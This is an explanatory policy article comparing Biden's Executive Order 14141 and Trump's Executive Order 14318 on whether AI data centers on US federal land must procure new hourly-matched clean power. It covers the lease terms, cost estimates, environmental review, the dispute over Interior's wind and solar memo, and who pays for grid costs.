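# Must AI data centers on US federal land bring their own clean power? Biden's Executive Order 14141 and Trump's Executive Order 14318

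## The two orders and the rule today

AI data centers are buildings full of specialized computers that companies use to train and run artificial-intelligence models, and they consume very large amounts of electricity. A company that builds one on US federal land does not currently have to bring its own clean power. For about six months in 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14141 called for companies to do so.

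President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 (the January order), *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to offer sites for AI data centers and to require in the leases that each developer secure enough new low-carbon electricity to cover the center's use hour by hour. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with Executive Order 14318 (the July order), *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The July order speeds up permits and opens federal land to data centers, but has no clean-power condition.

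No executive order since then, up to early December 2026, has restored the condition. The closest later presidential initiatives, listed in the University of Oklahoma's *AI Data Centers and Tribes*, are requests that companies "bring, build, or buy" their own energy and pledge to protect ratepayers (the households and businesses that pay electricity bills). These requests are not lease terms, and a company can meet the energy request with either gas-fired power or solar.

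Trump's July order removed the instruction for agencies to require clean power but does not forbid clean power. A developer can still choose it, and an agency can still try to negotiate for it in a particular lease.

### The government as landlord

An executive order instructs federal agencies but does not by itself bind private companies. A president who wanted every data center on private land to run on clean power would need a new law from Congress or an existing statute that allowed the requirement. The government has more control over federal land, because building on or through it generally requires authorization from the agency that manages it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*. The agency can attach conditions to that authorization, as a landlord can. Developers who dislike the conditions can build elsewhere, so the government's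 leverage depends on how much they want federal sites.

Energy Department land includes national laboratories and former uranium-enrichment plants. The department can lease this land or grant easements (rights to use it for a stated purpose) under the Atomic Energy Act and the law that set up the department, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands*.

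On military bases, the U.S. Code's *Leases* provision lets the secretary in charge lease out spare land "upon such terms" as the secretary thinks will serve national defense or the public interest. Biden relied on this sort of wide discretion. The provision also requires the tenant to pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. It limits leases to five years unless the secretary finds that a longer one would promote national defense or the public interest, and any serious data center project would need that finding.

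Public land here means the land that the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management (BLM) runs, most of it in 12 western states. The BLM's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* puts the total at roughly 245 million acres. Energy projects on this land usually use a right-of-way, which is permission to cross or occupy land for a purpose that the law allows, such as a pipeline, a power line or a solar farm. The BLM's *1004-0206 Supporting Statement 2025 Revisions* notes that a right-of-way comes with terms and a charge at fair market value. A lease, by contrast, gives a tenant a parcel for a term of years.

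Biden's order called for data centers on leased Energy Department and military land, and it directed BLM to look for public land where companies could hold rights-of-way for the clean power plants serving those data centers. Because the clean-power condition was in the leases, it would not have applied to a data center on public land even if the order had stayed in force.

Trump, by contrast, told the Interior Department to offer "appropriate authorizations" for sites it identifies, and BLM has been treating data centers as candidates for rights-of-way. In September 2026, Interior officials gave BLM's state directors three days to list suitable tracts, according to *The AI Boom Comes for America's Public Lands* (Our Public Lands & Waters, 2026), a conservation newsletter article that relays reporting by *The Washington Sun*.

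It is unclear whether a right-of-way can lawfully cover a data center. The purposes listed in the U.S. Code's *Grant, issue, or renewal of rights-of-way* include water systems, pipelines, electricity, communications and transport, plus a catch-all for other necessary facilities "in the public interest", but the list does not name data centers. Kate Groetzinger of the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, takes a narrow view in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (2026), arguing that a data center mainly benefits private industry and that BLM should use leases, as it does for marinas and farms. But the catch-all is worded loosely enough that BLM could plausibly fit a data center under it. Groetzinger says no court has ever applied that provision to such a project.

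### Power and environmental review in outline

Engineers measure a data center's power demand in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, and use gigawatts (GW), or thousands of megawatts, for the biggest campuses. To qualify as a "Data Center Project" under the July order, a facility must add more than 100 MW of demand.

Biden's definition of clean power was based on carbon dioxide emissions, so it covered nuclear, geothermal, wind and solar power but not ordinary gas plants. Trump's list of energy equipment eligible for support includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment and "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources". Wind and solar are not on the list. Dispatchable power is power that operators can turn on when needed, such as gas, coal or hydroelectric power, and baseload plants run more or less around the clock. Wind and solar output depends on the weather unless it is stored.

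The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. Letting a company use federal land is often such an action, so a project on a federal site can require a review that one on a private site might not. The most thorough review is an environmental impact statement, and an environmental assessment is a shorter one. An agency can skip both if the project falls under a "categorical exclusion", a class of actions that normally have no significant effect.

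Neither president could repeal NEPA by order, so each looked for a faster way to meet its requirements. NEPA still applies under the July order. BLM allowed a data center in Nevada based on an earlier study of a solar farm, but on 1 September 2026 the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges in the Interior Department, froze the approval. The board weighed the national priority on AI and then applied its ordinary NEPA standard, as the law firm Beatty Wozniak recounts in *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026). A bill from Representative Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, would tighten the rule by requiring a full impact statement for the largest data centers on public land (Portuondo, *Trump's data center push runs into a new demand for environmental review*, 2026). Perkins Coie warns developers in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations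 for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) that other federal and state requirements also apply, both to the data centers and to the plants that power them.

### From the January order to its revocation

Biden's order gave the Defense and Energy Secretaries until 28 February 2025 to each identify at least three sites, if possible, until 31 March to open competitive bidding, and until 30 June to announce any winners. Winning companies would aim to start construction by 1 January 2026 and reach full operation by the end of 2027. In the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), Biden said the plan would speed the clean energy transition without imposing new costs on American families.

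Almost all of this fell to the next administration, and Trump did not reject it at first. "I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers," he told reporters in his first week (Shivaram, NPR, 2025, *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*). On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which started work on an AI action plan, but he left Biden's order in place for another six months.

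The Energy Department then took a first step that looked much like Biden's. On 3 April it announced 16 possible sites in *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025). This was five weeks after the February deadline, but the department may have met the deadline privately, because the January order required the secretaries to publish their sites only when they invited bids. The department issued a request for information rather than inviting bids. Agencies use such requests to put questions to industry before deciding whether to offer anything. The department's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) states that it "does not constitute a solicitation".

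The 16 sites varied widely in size and power capacity. Among the smallest, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado offered 11 acres and said the plot could host a 100 MW data center. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago proposed 1 GW on 110 acres. The old uranium-enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, had a design capacity of up to 3 GW. For comparison, the six nuclear plants operating in Illinois have a combined capacity of about 11.5 GW.

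The department did not commit to one power source. It suggested nuclear reactors, enhanced geothermal systems, fuel cells, carbon capture, energy storage or a combination of these, and asked developers which interested them most. It also asked about fossil-fuel plants with either carbon capture or a "capture-ready" design, which would let the owner add the equipment later. A capture-ready plant that still released its carbon dioxide would not have met Biden's definition of clean power, which required at least 90 percent capture. Some of the site descriptions referred to gas more directly. Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island listed a possible new 750 MW gas plant nearby as the power source for its data center, and Oak Ridge in Tennessee mentioned a regional gas pipeline.

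The request cited Trump's order of 23 January as its policy basis and did not cite Biden's. The press release added a second Trump order, *Unleashing American Energy*. But the request's terms resembled those of Biden's order. The department wanted construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, in effect Biden's dates, and it suggested that developers might have to pay for all construction, operation and grid upgrades. Perkins Coie judged the request "largely consistent" with Biden's order, except that it did not require clean energy. Officials had probably kept the land program and dropped the power condition by April, more than three months before Trump formally revoked Biden's order.

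Bidding did not open that spring. In late May Trump signed a set of nuclear orders, one of which sought a first Energy Department data center site within 90 days, as ExchangeMonitor reported in *First DOE data center announcement sought within 90 days* (2025). The 30 June date for naming winners passed without the Energy Department opening a competition. Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July. The White House justified the revocation in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) by saying that Biden's order would have "saddled" development on federal land with pages of climate and DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) requirements.

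The Energy Department announced the four sites it had chosen on 24 July, according to Nuclear News' *Data centers planned at four DOE sites* (2025), and the law firm Pillsbury told clients to expect solicitations later in the year. On 8 September, the department asked for applications to lease land at Idaho National Laboratory, according to Holland & Knight's *DOE Opportunity To Lease INL Land For AI Data Centers* (2025).

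The military followed a similar course. The Air Force had been studying its bases since early 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*, but it did not invite bids until 15 October. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* attributes the offer to Trump's January and July orders and does not mention Biden's.

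Almost certainly, no lease carried the clean-power condition. Biden meant it to take effect through leases with winning bidders, but the Energy Department and the Air Force both invited bids only after Trump revoked Biden's order, and no lease with the condition is known. Nobody therefore learned whether developers would have accepted it, what it would have cost them, or whether they could have found enough new clean power by the end of 2027.

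### The two orders compared

Apart from power, the orders differ most over who carries the costs and how much the government asks of the companies it lets in.

| | January order (Biden) | July order (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| **Power source** | New clean power, deliverable to the data center and matched to its use hour by hour | No requirement; support for gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other dispatchable sources |
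| **Who pays** | Developers pay for power, transmission, environmental reviews, decommissioning and fair-market rent | No equivalent rule; the Commerce Department sets up financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives |
| **Environmental review** | One broad NEPA review first, then any further reviews that each site needs | Wider use of categorical exclusions; a presumption that federal aid below half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA |
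| **Deadlines** | Sites by 28 February, bidding by 31 March and winners by 30 June 2025; target of full operation by 31 December 2027 | None for choosing sites, signing leases or starting construction |
| **Other conditions** | Security standards, cooperation with government evaluations of AI models, plans to offer computing to small firms, and US-made chips or a plan to qualify them | To qualify for support, a project must commit $500 million, add more than 100 MW of demand, protect national security or obtain a designation from one of four secretaries |

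## The case for requiring new clean power

### What the lease term required

Biden's clean-power condition is in section 4(h)(ii) of the January order. As printed in the Federal Register, it required the Defense and Energy Secretaries to write leases under which a company running a data center on a federal site would "have procured sufficient new clean power generation resources with capacity value" to meet the center's planned needs. The power also had to be deliverable to the center and match its use hour by hour. These requirements ruled out cheaper ways of claiming to run on clean power.

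Because the power had to be "new," a developer could not buy up the output of a nuclear plant or dam that already served other customers. Biden's order did not define the word. But it told the secretaries to favor sites near planned power plants that had a grid connection agreement and had neither a buyer nor construction under way, so a project that was already planned would probably have counted. It is less clear whether a closed reactor that its owner restarted would have counted, and the secretaries would have had to settle that in the lease.

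"Procured" meant that a developer could contract for power from someone else's plant instead of building one. But the supply had to be in place "concurrent with operating" the data center, so a company could not run on ordinary grid power for ten years while waiting for a promised reactor.

"Capacity value" is how much of a plant's output grid planners can count on when electricity is scarce. A solar farm may produce plenty of electricity over a year but none at six o'clock on a January evening. The order did not allow a developer to buy only solar power and leave the local utility to find another plant for such evenings.

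The requirement that clean power be "deliverable" ruled out plants on distant grids. Companies often sign virtual power purchase agreements, which are financial contracts with a wind or solar farm. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) notes that these deals let a company claim clean energy from regions with no connection to the grids its data centers use. The plants could be outside the leased site, on public or private land, as long as their power could reach the data center.

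The definition of clean power in section 3(e) included hydroelectric, wave and tidal power as well as solar, wind, geothermal and nuclear. Coal and gas plants that met the 90 percent capture threshold also had to store the carbon dioxide permanently. The threshold was an annual figure, so a gas plant could fall short in some hours and make up for it in others, even though clean power had to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour. The definition also did not count methane that leaks from gas wells and pipelines.

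The secretaries had to require these terms only "to the extent consistent with" their legal authorities and with national defense, national security or the public interest. A secretary who decided that the condition would delay a data center the military needed could have softened or dropped it. Environmental groups could not have used the order to sue over that choice because, under its last section, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

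The order did not expressly bar fossil-fueled backup. It directed the Environmental Protection Agency to help developers obtain air-quality permits quickly, which suggests that officials expected some fuel-burning equipment on the sites, such as diesel generators or gas plants with carbon capture. A diesel generator that ran only when the grid failed would probably have been acceptable, but a developer that relied on a gas turbine every winter evening would still have had to buy clean power for those hours. The order set no tolerance for small shortfalls and no penalty, so the leases would have had to cover events such as a battery breakdown.

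### Hourly matching in numbers

The hourly test was the most demanding part of the condition. A hypothetical data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. A 400 MW solar farm with a capacity factor of 25 percent, meaning that its output averages a quarter of its maximum, generates the same amount on an average day. Under annual matching, the usual corporate method, a company could build that farm and say that its data center runs entirely on clean energy.

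Suppose the solar farm can carry the full load for 10 hours a day. It then supplies 1,000 MWh directly, and the other 1,400 MWh must come from storage or other clean plants. The farm has 1,400 MWh of surplus daytime output to store, but batteries lose some energy. If the battery returns 80 percent, the company must put in 1,750 MWh to get 1,400 MWh back, so the farm has to grow from 400 MW to about 460 MW. That size covers an average day, but a cloudy week in December would require a much bigger farm, a much bigger battery or a different source.

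Without storage, the company in this example gets 58 percent of its electricity from other sources on the grid while reporting 100 percent clean energy. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) similarly reports that companies matching all their annual use with wind or solar may still depend on carbon-emitting grid power for over half of their demand.

Google, which has gone further than most companies on hourly matching, reported an hourly matching score of 66 percent for 2024, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*. Google's method also counts clean power already on the local grid, which Biden's condition did not. A single new site chosen for good sun or geothermal heat could do better than Google's worldwide average. Even so, Biden was asking developers to do within three years, using only new plants, something Google had not managed with old and new plants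 together.

### Why Biden wanted it

Section 2(c) of the order gives the main reasons. New data centers should not "take clean power away from other end users", leave the grid short of supply or increase its emissions. If a data center contracts to buy power from an existing nuclear plant, the plant's former customers still need electricity, and a gas or coal plant will probably run more to supply them. The data center could then report using clean power even though total emissions had risen. New clean plants that generate power during the hours when the data center uses it would avoid most of this problem.

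Electricity is the right target for anyone who wants to limit a data center's environmental harm. It generally accounts for more than 90 percent of a center's environmental footprint, according to research cited in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). Without a requirement, the largest operators have not chosen especially clean power. *Bidding Against Bezos* (Food and Water Watch, 2026) estimates that fossil fuels supplied around 60 percent of the electricity at the biggest data centers between May 2024 and April 2025, and that emissions per unit of electricity were 52 percent above the grid average.

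There is decent evidence that the hourly part of the rule matters for emissions. SciTechDaily's *Princeton Study Uncovers Unseen Pitfalls of Popular Clean Energy Procurement Methods* (2024) reports that a Princeton-led study found hourly matching cut emissions significantly, while annual matching had little long-term effect. But the size of the benefit depends on the region. Canary Media describes modeling by Princeton's ZERO Lab that included PJM, the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. There, hourly matching cut emissions slightly more than annual matching, and only when buyers covered a high share of their hours with clean power. PJM had little wind and solar at the start, so new clean power displaced fossil plants at almost any hour.

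Section 2(d) adds that data centers should not raise energy costs for American consumers and businesses. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) estimates that existing centers have already raised wholesale electricity prices by 2 to 6 percent on average nationwide. Section 4(h)(iii) of Biden's order required developers to pay all costs, including any that a utility incurred because of the project. Developers might still have had some federal help with financing, since the order told agencies to check whether their loan programs could support the projects.

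Protecting household bills is a weaker reason to require *clean* power than cutting emissions. Households are better off if a data center brings enough new supply and pays for its own wires, but a new gas plant can provide that supply too. Biden could have kept the cost rule, required new power of any kind, and still protected ratepayers from much of the burden. Wind and solar do have one advantage for ratepayers, since their costs do not jump when the price of gas does.

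Biden also wanted data centers to be early customers for new energy technologies, and his order named geothermal power, nuclear power and long-duration storage. He asked the Interior Department to designate at least five zones for geothermal development, and the Defense and Energy Departments to list ten sites for new reactors. This made sense as industrial policy because AI companies have money and want steady power, which reactors and geothermal plants produce.

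However, leases were to set a target of full operation by 31 December 2027, while the reactors on the nuclear list were to be ready only by the end of 2035. Newkirk and colleagues cite earlier research finding that small reactors and advanced geothermal plants were unlikely to have mature supply chains in time for near-term AI demand. To meet the condition, the first data centers would therefore have relied mostly on solar and wind with batteries, plus any suitable projects that were already well advanced.

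The 2027 date was also only a target, while the clean-power condition was a requirement. The order allowed a data center to open earlier at less than full capacity, so a developer with a half-finished solar farm might have switched on half the computers. A developer with no new clean power would have had to wait or ask the secretary for relief.

### Reactions in January 2025

Few people objected publicly in January that the order was too strict. Tech industry groups welcomed it (Parvini 2025, *Biden signs AI order to allow energy resources to be built quickly*, Associated Press). Chip Pickering, chief executive of one such group, INCOMPAS (2025), commended the plan on 14 January and called energy supplies and data infrastructure the "bedrock" of American AI. The statement did not mention the clean-power condition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, praised Biden as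 "the industrial policy president" (MacKenzie, *Biden Signs Data Center Executive Order*). Moody's, the credit-rating company, called the order good for the industry's credit but warned that power availability would remain a key constraint (Bisnow, *Biden Issues Executive Order Freeing Up Federal Land For Data Centers*).

Representative Chuck Fleischmann, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the House panel that funds the Energy Department, came closest to complaining that Biden's order was too strict. He said incoming Trump officials were fully behind nuclear and gas for data centers, according to Axios' *Biden AI plan leaves unresolved questions about natural gas' role* (2025). Biden's definition of clean power included nuclear but not ordinary gas. Six months later, the Trump White House explicitly complained about the order's climate requirements when it revoked it.

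Several environmental groups supported Biden's order. The League of Conservation Voters' *LCV Statement on Data Center Executive Order* (2025) said it pointed development "in the right direction". In Environment America's *Biden issues executive order to fast-track data centers for AI* (2025), the group's Johanna Neumann said the order would help keep the AI race from becoming "a race to the bottom for the environment and our health", and Abe Scarr of U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, backed the cost rule. Both urged the next administration to keep these protections. The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, later advised Trump to think hard before cutting the order, mainly because of the energy capacity it could add.

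Others thought Biden had conceded too much. In Friends of the Earth's *Biden Administration's Move to Expand Data Centers for AI*, Karen Orenstein called it "unwise" to fast-track data centers at all and predicted that their growth would prolong fossil fuel use and raise bills. The activist group Demand Progress called the order a "giveaway to Big Tech snake oil salesmen", Bisnow reported. Ben Inskeep of Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana objected to data centers getting "exclusions from bedrock environmental laws", according to CIO Dive.

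Inskeep's complaint is hard to reconcile with the League of Conservation Voters' statement that data centers would face the same environmental review as other projects. Each was partly right, because NEPA still applied but the order told agencies to look for new categorical exclusions from NEPA's longer studies.

A clean-power condition answers only part of Orenstein's objection. Solar panels, batteries and grid connections are in limited supply, so a developer who uses them to run a new data center may be taking them from a project that would have replaced a coal plant. Even if the condition stopped the data center from adding to emissions, the country's power could still get cleaner by less than it would have without the data center. But the critics preferred fewer data centers, and federal leasing rules could not achieve that while companies were free to build on private land.

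### What hourly-matched clean power costs

No lease was ever signed on these terms, so the cost of the condition has to be estimated with models. Most of the recent models cover data centers that generate their own power on site, often with no grid connection. Biden's January order was easier to meet because it let developers use the grid and combine wind, solar and other plants in different places. These models therefore probably overstate what the condition would have cost.

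S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) compared two ways to power a hypothetical 627 MW data center in West Texas from 2028. Over 20 years, electricity from a combined-cycle gas plant, an efficient type that generates extra power from its waste heat, would cost $61 per MWh. Solar with batteries would cost $130 per MWh before tax credits and would require 2,705 MW of panels, 4.3 times the center's load, and a 903 MW battery that could run for 10 hours. At full load, the difference would be about $380 million a year.

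S&P Global assumed that all the solar power would go through the battery and that a fifth of it would be lost there. This overstates the loss, because daytime output can go straight to the computers. S&P Global also sized the system for average weather, which favors solar too much, and it acknowledged that the data center would run short of power during several dark days in a row. The gas plant would also be unavailable for 2 to 9 percent of the year, or up to 33 days, because of repairs and maintenance.

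Backup adds a good deal to the cost of on-site gas. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) compared nine on-site technologies and found that combined-cycle gas cost $47 per MWh for generation alone but about $114 with everything a complete site needs, including charges for standby power from the grid. None of the nine was cheaper than ordinary grid supply. A developer under Biden's order could have kept a grid connection and bought clean power through it, which may well have been the cheapest way to comply.

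Newkirk and colleagues modeled AI training centers across the continental United States and designed four equally reliable power systems for each location: a grid connection, off-grid gas with diesel backup, and two kinds of off-grid solar with batteries. One solar design used conventional alternating current. The other used only direct current, which solar panels produce and computer chips use, so it needed less equipment and lost less power in conversion. On average, it cost 18 percent less, a saving of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Those figures imply that even the cheaper solar design cost very roughly 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $400 per MWh, about three times S&P Global's estimate for sunny West Texas. Running on solar alone is very expensive in cloudy places when the power must never fail.

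Solar with batteries was rarely the cheapest option on energy cost alone. The result changed when Newkirk and colleagues added the value of the computing that a company can't do while it waits for power. They expected solar and batteries to be ready sooner, and AI computing is worth far more than the electricity it uses. With that value included, the direct-current solar design had the lowest cost in 85 percent of locations, or 55 percent if developers could get gas plants faster than current waiting lists suggest.

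This is the best available answer to the objection that clean power means delay, though it depends heavily on how long gas takes to arrive and how much a company values an early start. It may also make solar look better than it is, because the model uses weather from a typical year. NYU's *New Study Highlights the Weather-Driven Costs of 24/7 Clean Power Matching* found that systems planned around a single year's weather could fall short in others. That study looked at hydrogen plants, which can often slow down during a week with little sun, but an AI company would be more reluctant to do so.

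Batteries can also help a data center connect to the grid sooner. Brancucci, Cutler and Jenkins (2025), in *Flexible Data Centers*, studied centers that supply some of their own power when the grid is under strain. Energy Connects' *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says* (2025) reports that such centers can connect faster whether they use batteries, solar panels or gas turbines. A developer who bought batteries to meet Biden's hourly test would also have got some of this benefit.

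Much of the cost of hourly matching comes from the last few percent. Canary Media reports that the cost climbs as buyers approach 100 percent, especially with today's technologies. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) therefore proposes 90 percent solar and 10 percent gas, since using a little gas in the worst weather saves a great deal on batteries. Clean alternatives for those hours exist but are less proven. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* finds that storing hydrogen in underground salt caverns would save a 1 GW off-grid center $1.1 billion a year compared with batteries alone. That is about $125 for every MWh the center uses, nearly as much as the entire cost S&P Global gives for solar power in Texas.

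The 90/10 design would have failed Biden's condition, because gas without carbon capture could not count toward the match even for a tenth of the hours. A rule that required new clean power for 90 percent of hours would have been much cheaper to meet and would have kept most of the cut in the data center's own emissions. The secretaries might have been able to accept such a deal under the order's public-interest wording, but developers had no assurance that they would.

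## The case for speed and any power source

Biden's order focused on the risk that data centers would strain the grid and add to emissions. Trump's July order responded to a different worry, that federal rules would stop companies from building data centers quickly enough. Its stated aim in the Federal Register is a "rapid and efficient buildout" achieved by "easing Federal regulatory burdens".

### Which projects qualify, and for what

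Most of the order's benefits go to "Qualifying Projects." A project qualifies if it meets any one of four tests: its sponsor commits at least $500 million in capital spending, it adds more than 100 MW of electric load, it protects national security, or the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

Any AI data center large enough to fall under the order qualifies automatically, because the order defines a Data Center Project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new load. The other tests matter mainly for supporting projects, such as gas pipelines, substations, power plants and chip factories. A long pipeline uses little electricity but could meet the $500 million cost threshold. A small substation would miss both thresholds, but a secretary could still designate it.

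Section 3 requires the Commerce Secretary to launch a financial support program, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (promises to buy what a project produces). Agencies must list the support they already offer. The order provides no new money, so the section's value depends on existing programs and on Congress.

### Faster reviews and permits

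Section 5 gave agencies 10 days to list categorical exclusions from NEPA's longer studies that could help Qualifying Projects. It also told the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that coordinates NEPA, to work with agencies on new ones. A 1,000-acre campus with its own power plant may affect the environment too much to qualify for an exclusion. *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid* (Plautz and Marshall, 2025) quotes James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, as saying that exclusions were no "silver bullet" because courts would make up their own minds. But he expected the government to win more of these cases because the Supreme Court had recently narrowed the effects that agencies must study.

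Under the same section, federal financial aid does not trigger NEPA if the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses it. The order presumes that an agency lacks this control when its aid covers less than half of the project's cost. Suppose the Energy Department lends $900 million toward a $2 billion gas plant on private land. The loan covers 45 percent of the cost, so it presumably triggers no review. If the loan were $1.1 billion, the presumption would not apply, and the department would have to judge how much control it had.

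This helps much less on federal land, where the lease or right-of-way can trigger NEPA even if the developer takes no federal money.

Section 6 uses FAST-41, a program Congress created in 2015 to coordinate permits for large infrastructure projects. Once an agency puts a project forward, the head of the federal permitting council has 30 days to name it a "transparency project". The council can then publish the project's permit schedule on a public dashboard, and it is supposed to move eligible projects quickly to full FAST-41 coverage. A published deadline puts pressure on slow agencies, but the developer still needs every permit.

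Sections 7 and 8 cover pollution, wildlife and water. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must find contaminated sites that developers could reuse and revise rules that slow Qualifying Projects. Wildlife agencies must hold a single consultation covering the next 10 years of common construction activities, which could spare developers from repeating the same analysis at each site. The Army must consider whether data centers need their own nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day as the order, would let developers use such a permit without notifying the government before construction, S&P Global reports.

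Many of these tools also apply to projects on private land, so a company can get much of what the order offers without building on a federal site.

Under Section 9 of Trump's order, the Interior and Energy Departments "shall" offer authorizations for federal sites that their secretaries choose after consulting industry. They must also consult the Commerce Department about which companies receive the authorizations. The Defense Secretary has more freedom over whether to act, but must lease competitively. Biden had called for competitive bidding at the Energy Department as well. Trump's order doesn't require it there, although the department has invited applications anyway.

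### Does the order cover all energy sources?

Trump's Executive Order 14318 is only partly neutral between power sources. A data center qualifies whatever it runs on, so one powered entirely by solar panels has the same status as one powered by coal. The order treats power plants less evenly, since its list of energy equipment names gas and coal but not wind or solar.

The order does not exclude them either. Its list of equipment follows the word "including", which normally introduces examples, and the wider definition covers any infrastructure on which data centers "depend". A solar farm built to run a data center fits that definition reasonably well. With enough batteries, it might also count as dispatchable baseload power, which the order does not define. But a gas developer can point to the list, while a solar developer would have to persuade officials who have shown little sympathy for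 solar.

### The Interior Department's wind and solar memo

Eight days earlier, on 15 July 2025, the Interior Department had issued a memo, *Departmental Review Procedures for Decisions, Actions, Consultations, and Other Undertakings*. It requires three offices, ending with the secretary's, to review every departmental decision about wind and solar facilities. Gregory Wischer, a deputy chief of staff, listed 69 kinds of action that needed Secretary Doug Burgum's approval, according to E&E News' *Interior directive*.

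The department said it was "levelling the playing field" for sources such as "clean coal and domestic natural gas" in *Interior Ends Preferential Treatment for Unreliable, Subsidy-Dependent Wind and Solar Energy* (2025). It also planned to end discounts on the fees that wind and solar developers pay to use public land. Ending a discount could fairly count as leveling. But the memo requires the secretary's signature for a solar farm and nothing similar for a gas plant, which puts solar at a disadvantage.

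Renewable trade groups, conservation groups and prominent Democrats attacked the memo, while supporters called it overdue after four years of favoritism under Biden, according to *Interior's new solar, wind policy sparks concerns of 'shadow ban'* (2025), an article posted by Rep. Huffman's office. On 1 August Burgum went further and ordered staff to permit only the energy projects with the highest "capacity density" among the alternatives, according to the department's announcement, *Secretary Burgum Announces Order to Rein In Environmentally Damaging Wind and Solar* (2025). Wind and solar do badly on that measure because they need a lot of land for each megawatt.

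Regional clean-energy groups sued in December 2025. On 21 April 2026, Judge Denise Casper of the federal district court in Massachusetts temporarily blocked the memo, part of the August order and three other policies (law firm Crowell & Moring, *Federal Court Blocks Trump Administration Policies Restricting Wind and Solar Permitting*, 2026). Casper found the memo likely unlawful because the department had not explained its break with past practice. She also accepted expert testimony that about 57 GW of wind and solar projects faced cancellation or a material risk of delay. The injunction protects only the groups that sued and their members.

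Burgum called it "absurd" for one judge to decide how the Interior Department issues permits and said the department would appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Shouldn't Decide Interior's Permitting Rules, Burgum Says*, 2026). In June, Casper refused to end the lawsuit (Farah, *Court rejects Trump bid to end lawsuit over solar and wind policies*, 2026).

Some solar projects have started moving forward again. By late June, Interior agencies had told the developers of about 30 projects that they would begin considering their applications, and roughly 30 more projects had moved forward after the injunction (Stevenson, 2026, *How to get a renewable energy project permitted under Trump*). Hundreds of others still faced major obstacles. In August, three Democratic senators accused the Interior Department of defying the court by making developers repeatedly prove that the injunction covered them (*Bennet,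 Hickenlooper, Luján Demand Trump Administration Comply with Injunction*, 2026).

Wind projects have fared worse. Most of the wind farms that BLM was considering under Biden had left the permitting process by March 2026 (Stevenson, *Interior bends on solar, but wind energy on public lands remains stalled*, 2026). In November, about 400 onshore wind projects were waiting for the Pentagon to act, which a Pentagon official blamed on a staff shortage (DiGangi, *Around 400 onshore wind projects await DOD action, official tells court*, 2026).

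### The administration's argument

The administration argues for speed mainly because it wants the United States to dominate China in AI, a goal of its Action Plan, as Lai (2025) reports in *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development*. It thinks the country that builds computing capacity fastest will have a large advantage. In the plan, the administration complains that environmental permitting and other rules make it "almost impossible" to build this infrastructure in the United States, according to White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development*.

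Its second argument is reliability. A data center needs power at night and in calm weather, and a gas or nuclear plant can supply it then without a huge battery. The plan therefore prioritizes "reliable, dispatchable power sources" and opposes closing existing plants early, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

Together, these arguments make a serious case against Biden's clean-power condition. If a two-year delay could end the country's lead in AI, it makes little sense to hold up a finished data center because its solar farm is late. Companies that want clean power can still buy it. The condition was also rigid, and very expensive to meet in the last few percent of hours.

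But this case supports dropping the clean power requirement, not slowing down wind and solar, which would add to supply whether or not anyone had to buy from them. An administration that cared only about speed would have fast-tracked every power source.

The White House's complaint about "pages of DEI and climate requirements" is partly fair. The clean-power condition was a demanding climate requirement, but the White House did not identify the DEI provisions it meant. By revoking the whole order, Trump also removed the rule that developers pay all the costs of their projects. That rule has nothing to do with DEI and is popular with people who care little about the climate.

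### Who pays

The July order does not specify who should pay for a data center's power or for the grid upgrades it needs. The administration returned to this question as worry about electricity bills grew, and on 4 March 2026 seven companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), they will "build, bring, or buy" the new generation they need and pay for all the power lines and other upgrades that serve them. They will also negotiate separate rates with utilities and pay those rates even if they don't use the electricity. Otherwise, if a utility built a plant for a data center that never opened, households could be left with the bill.

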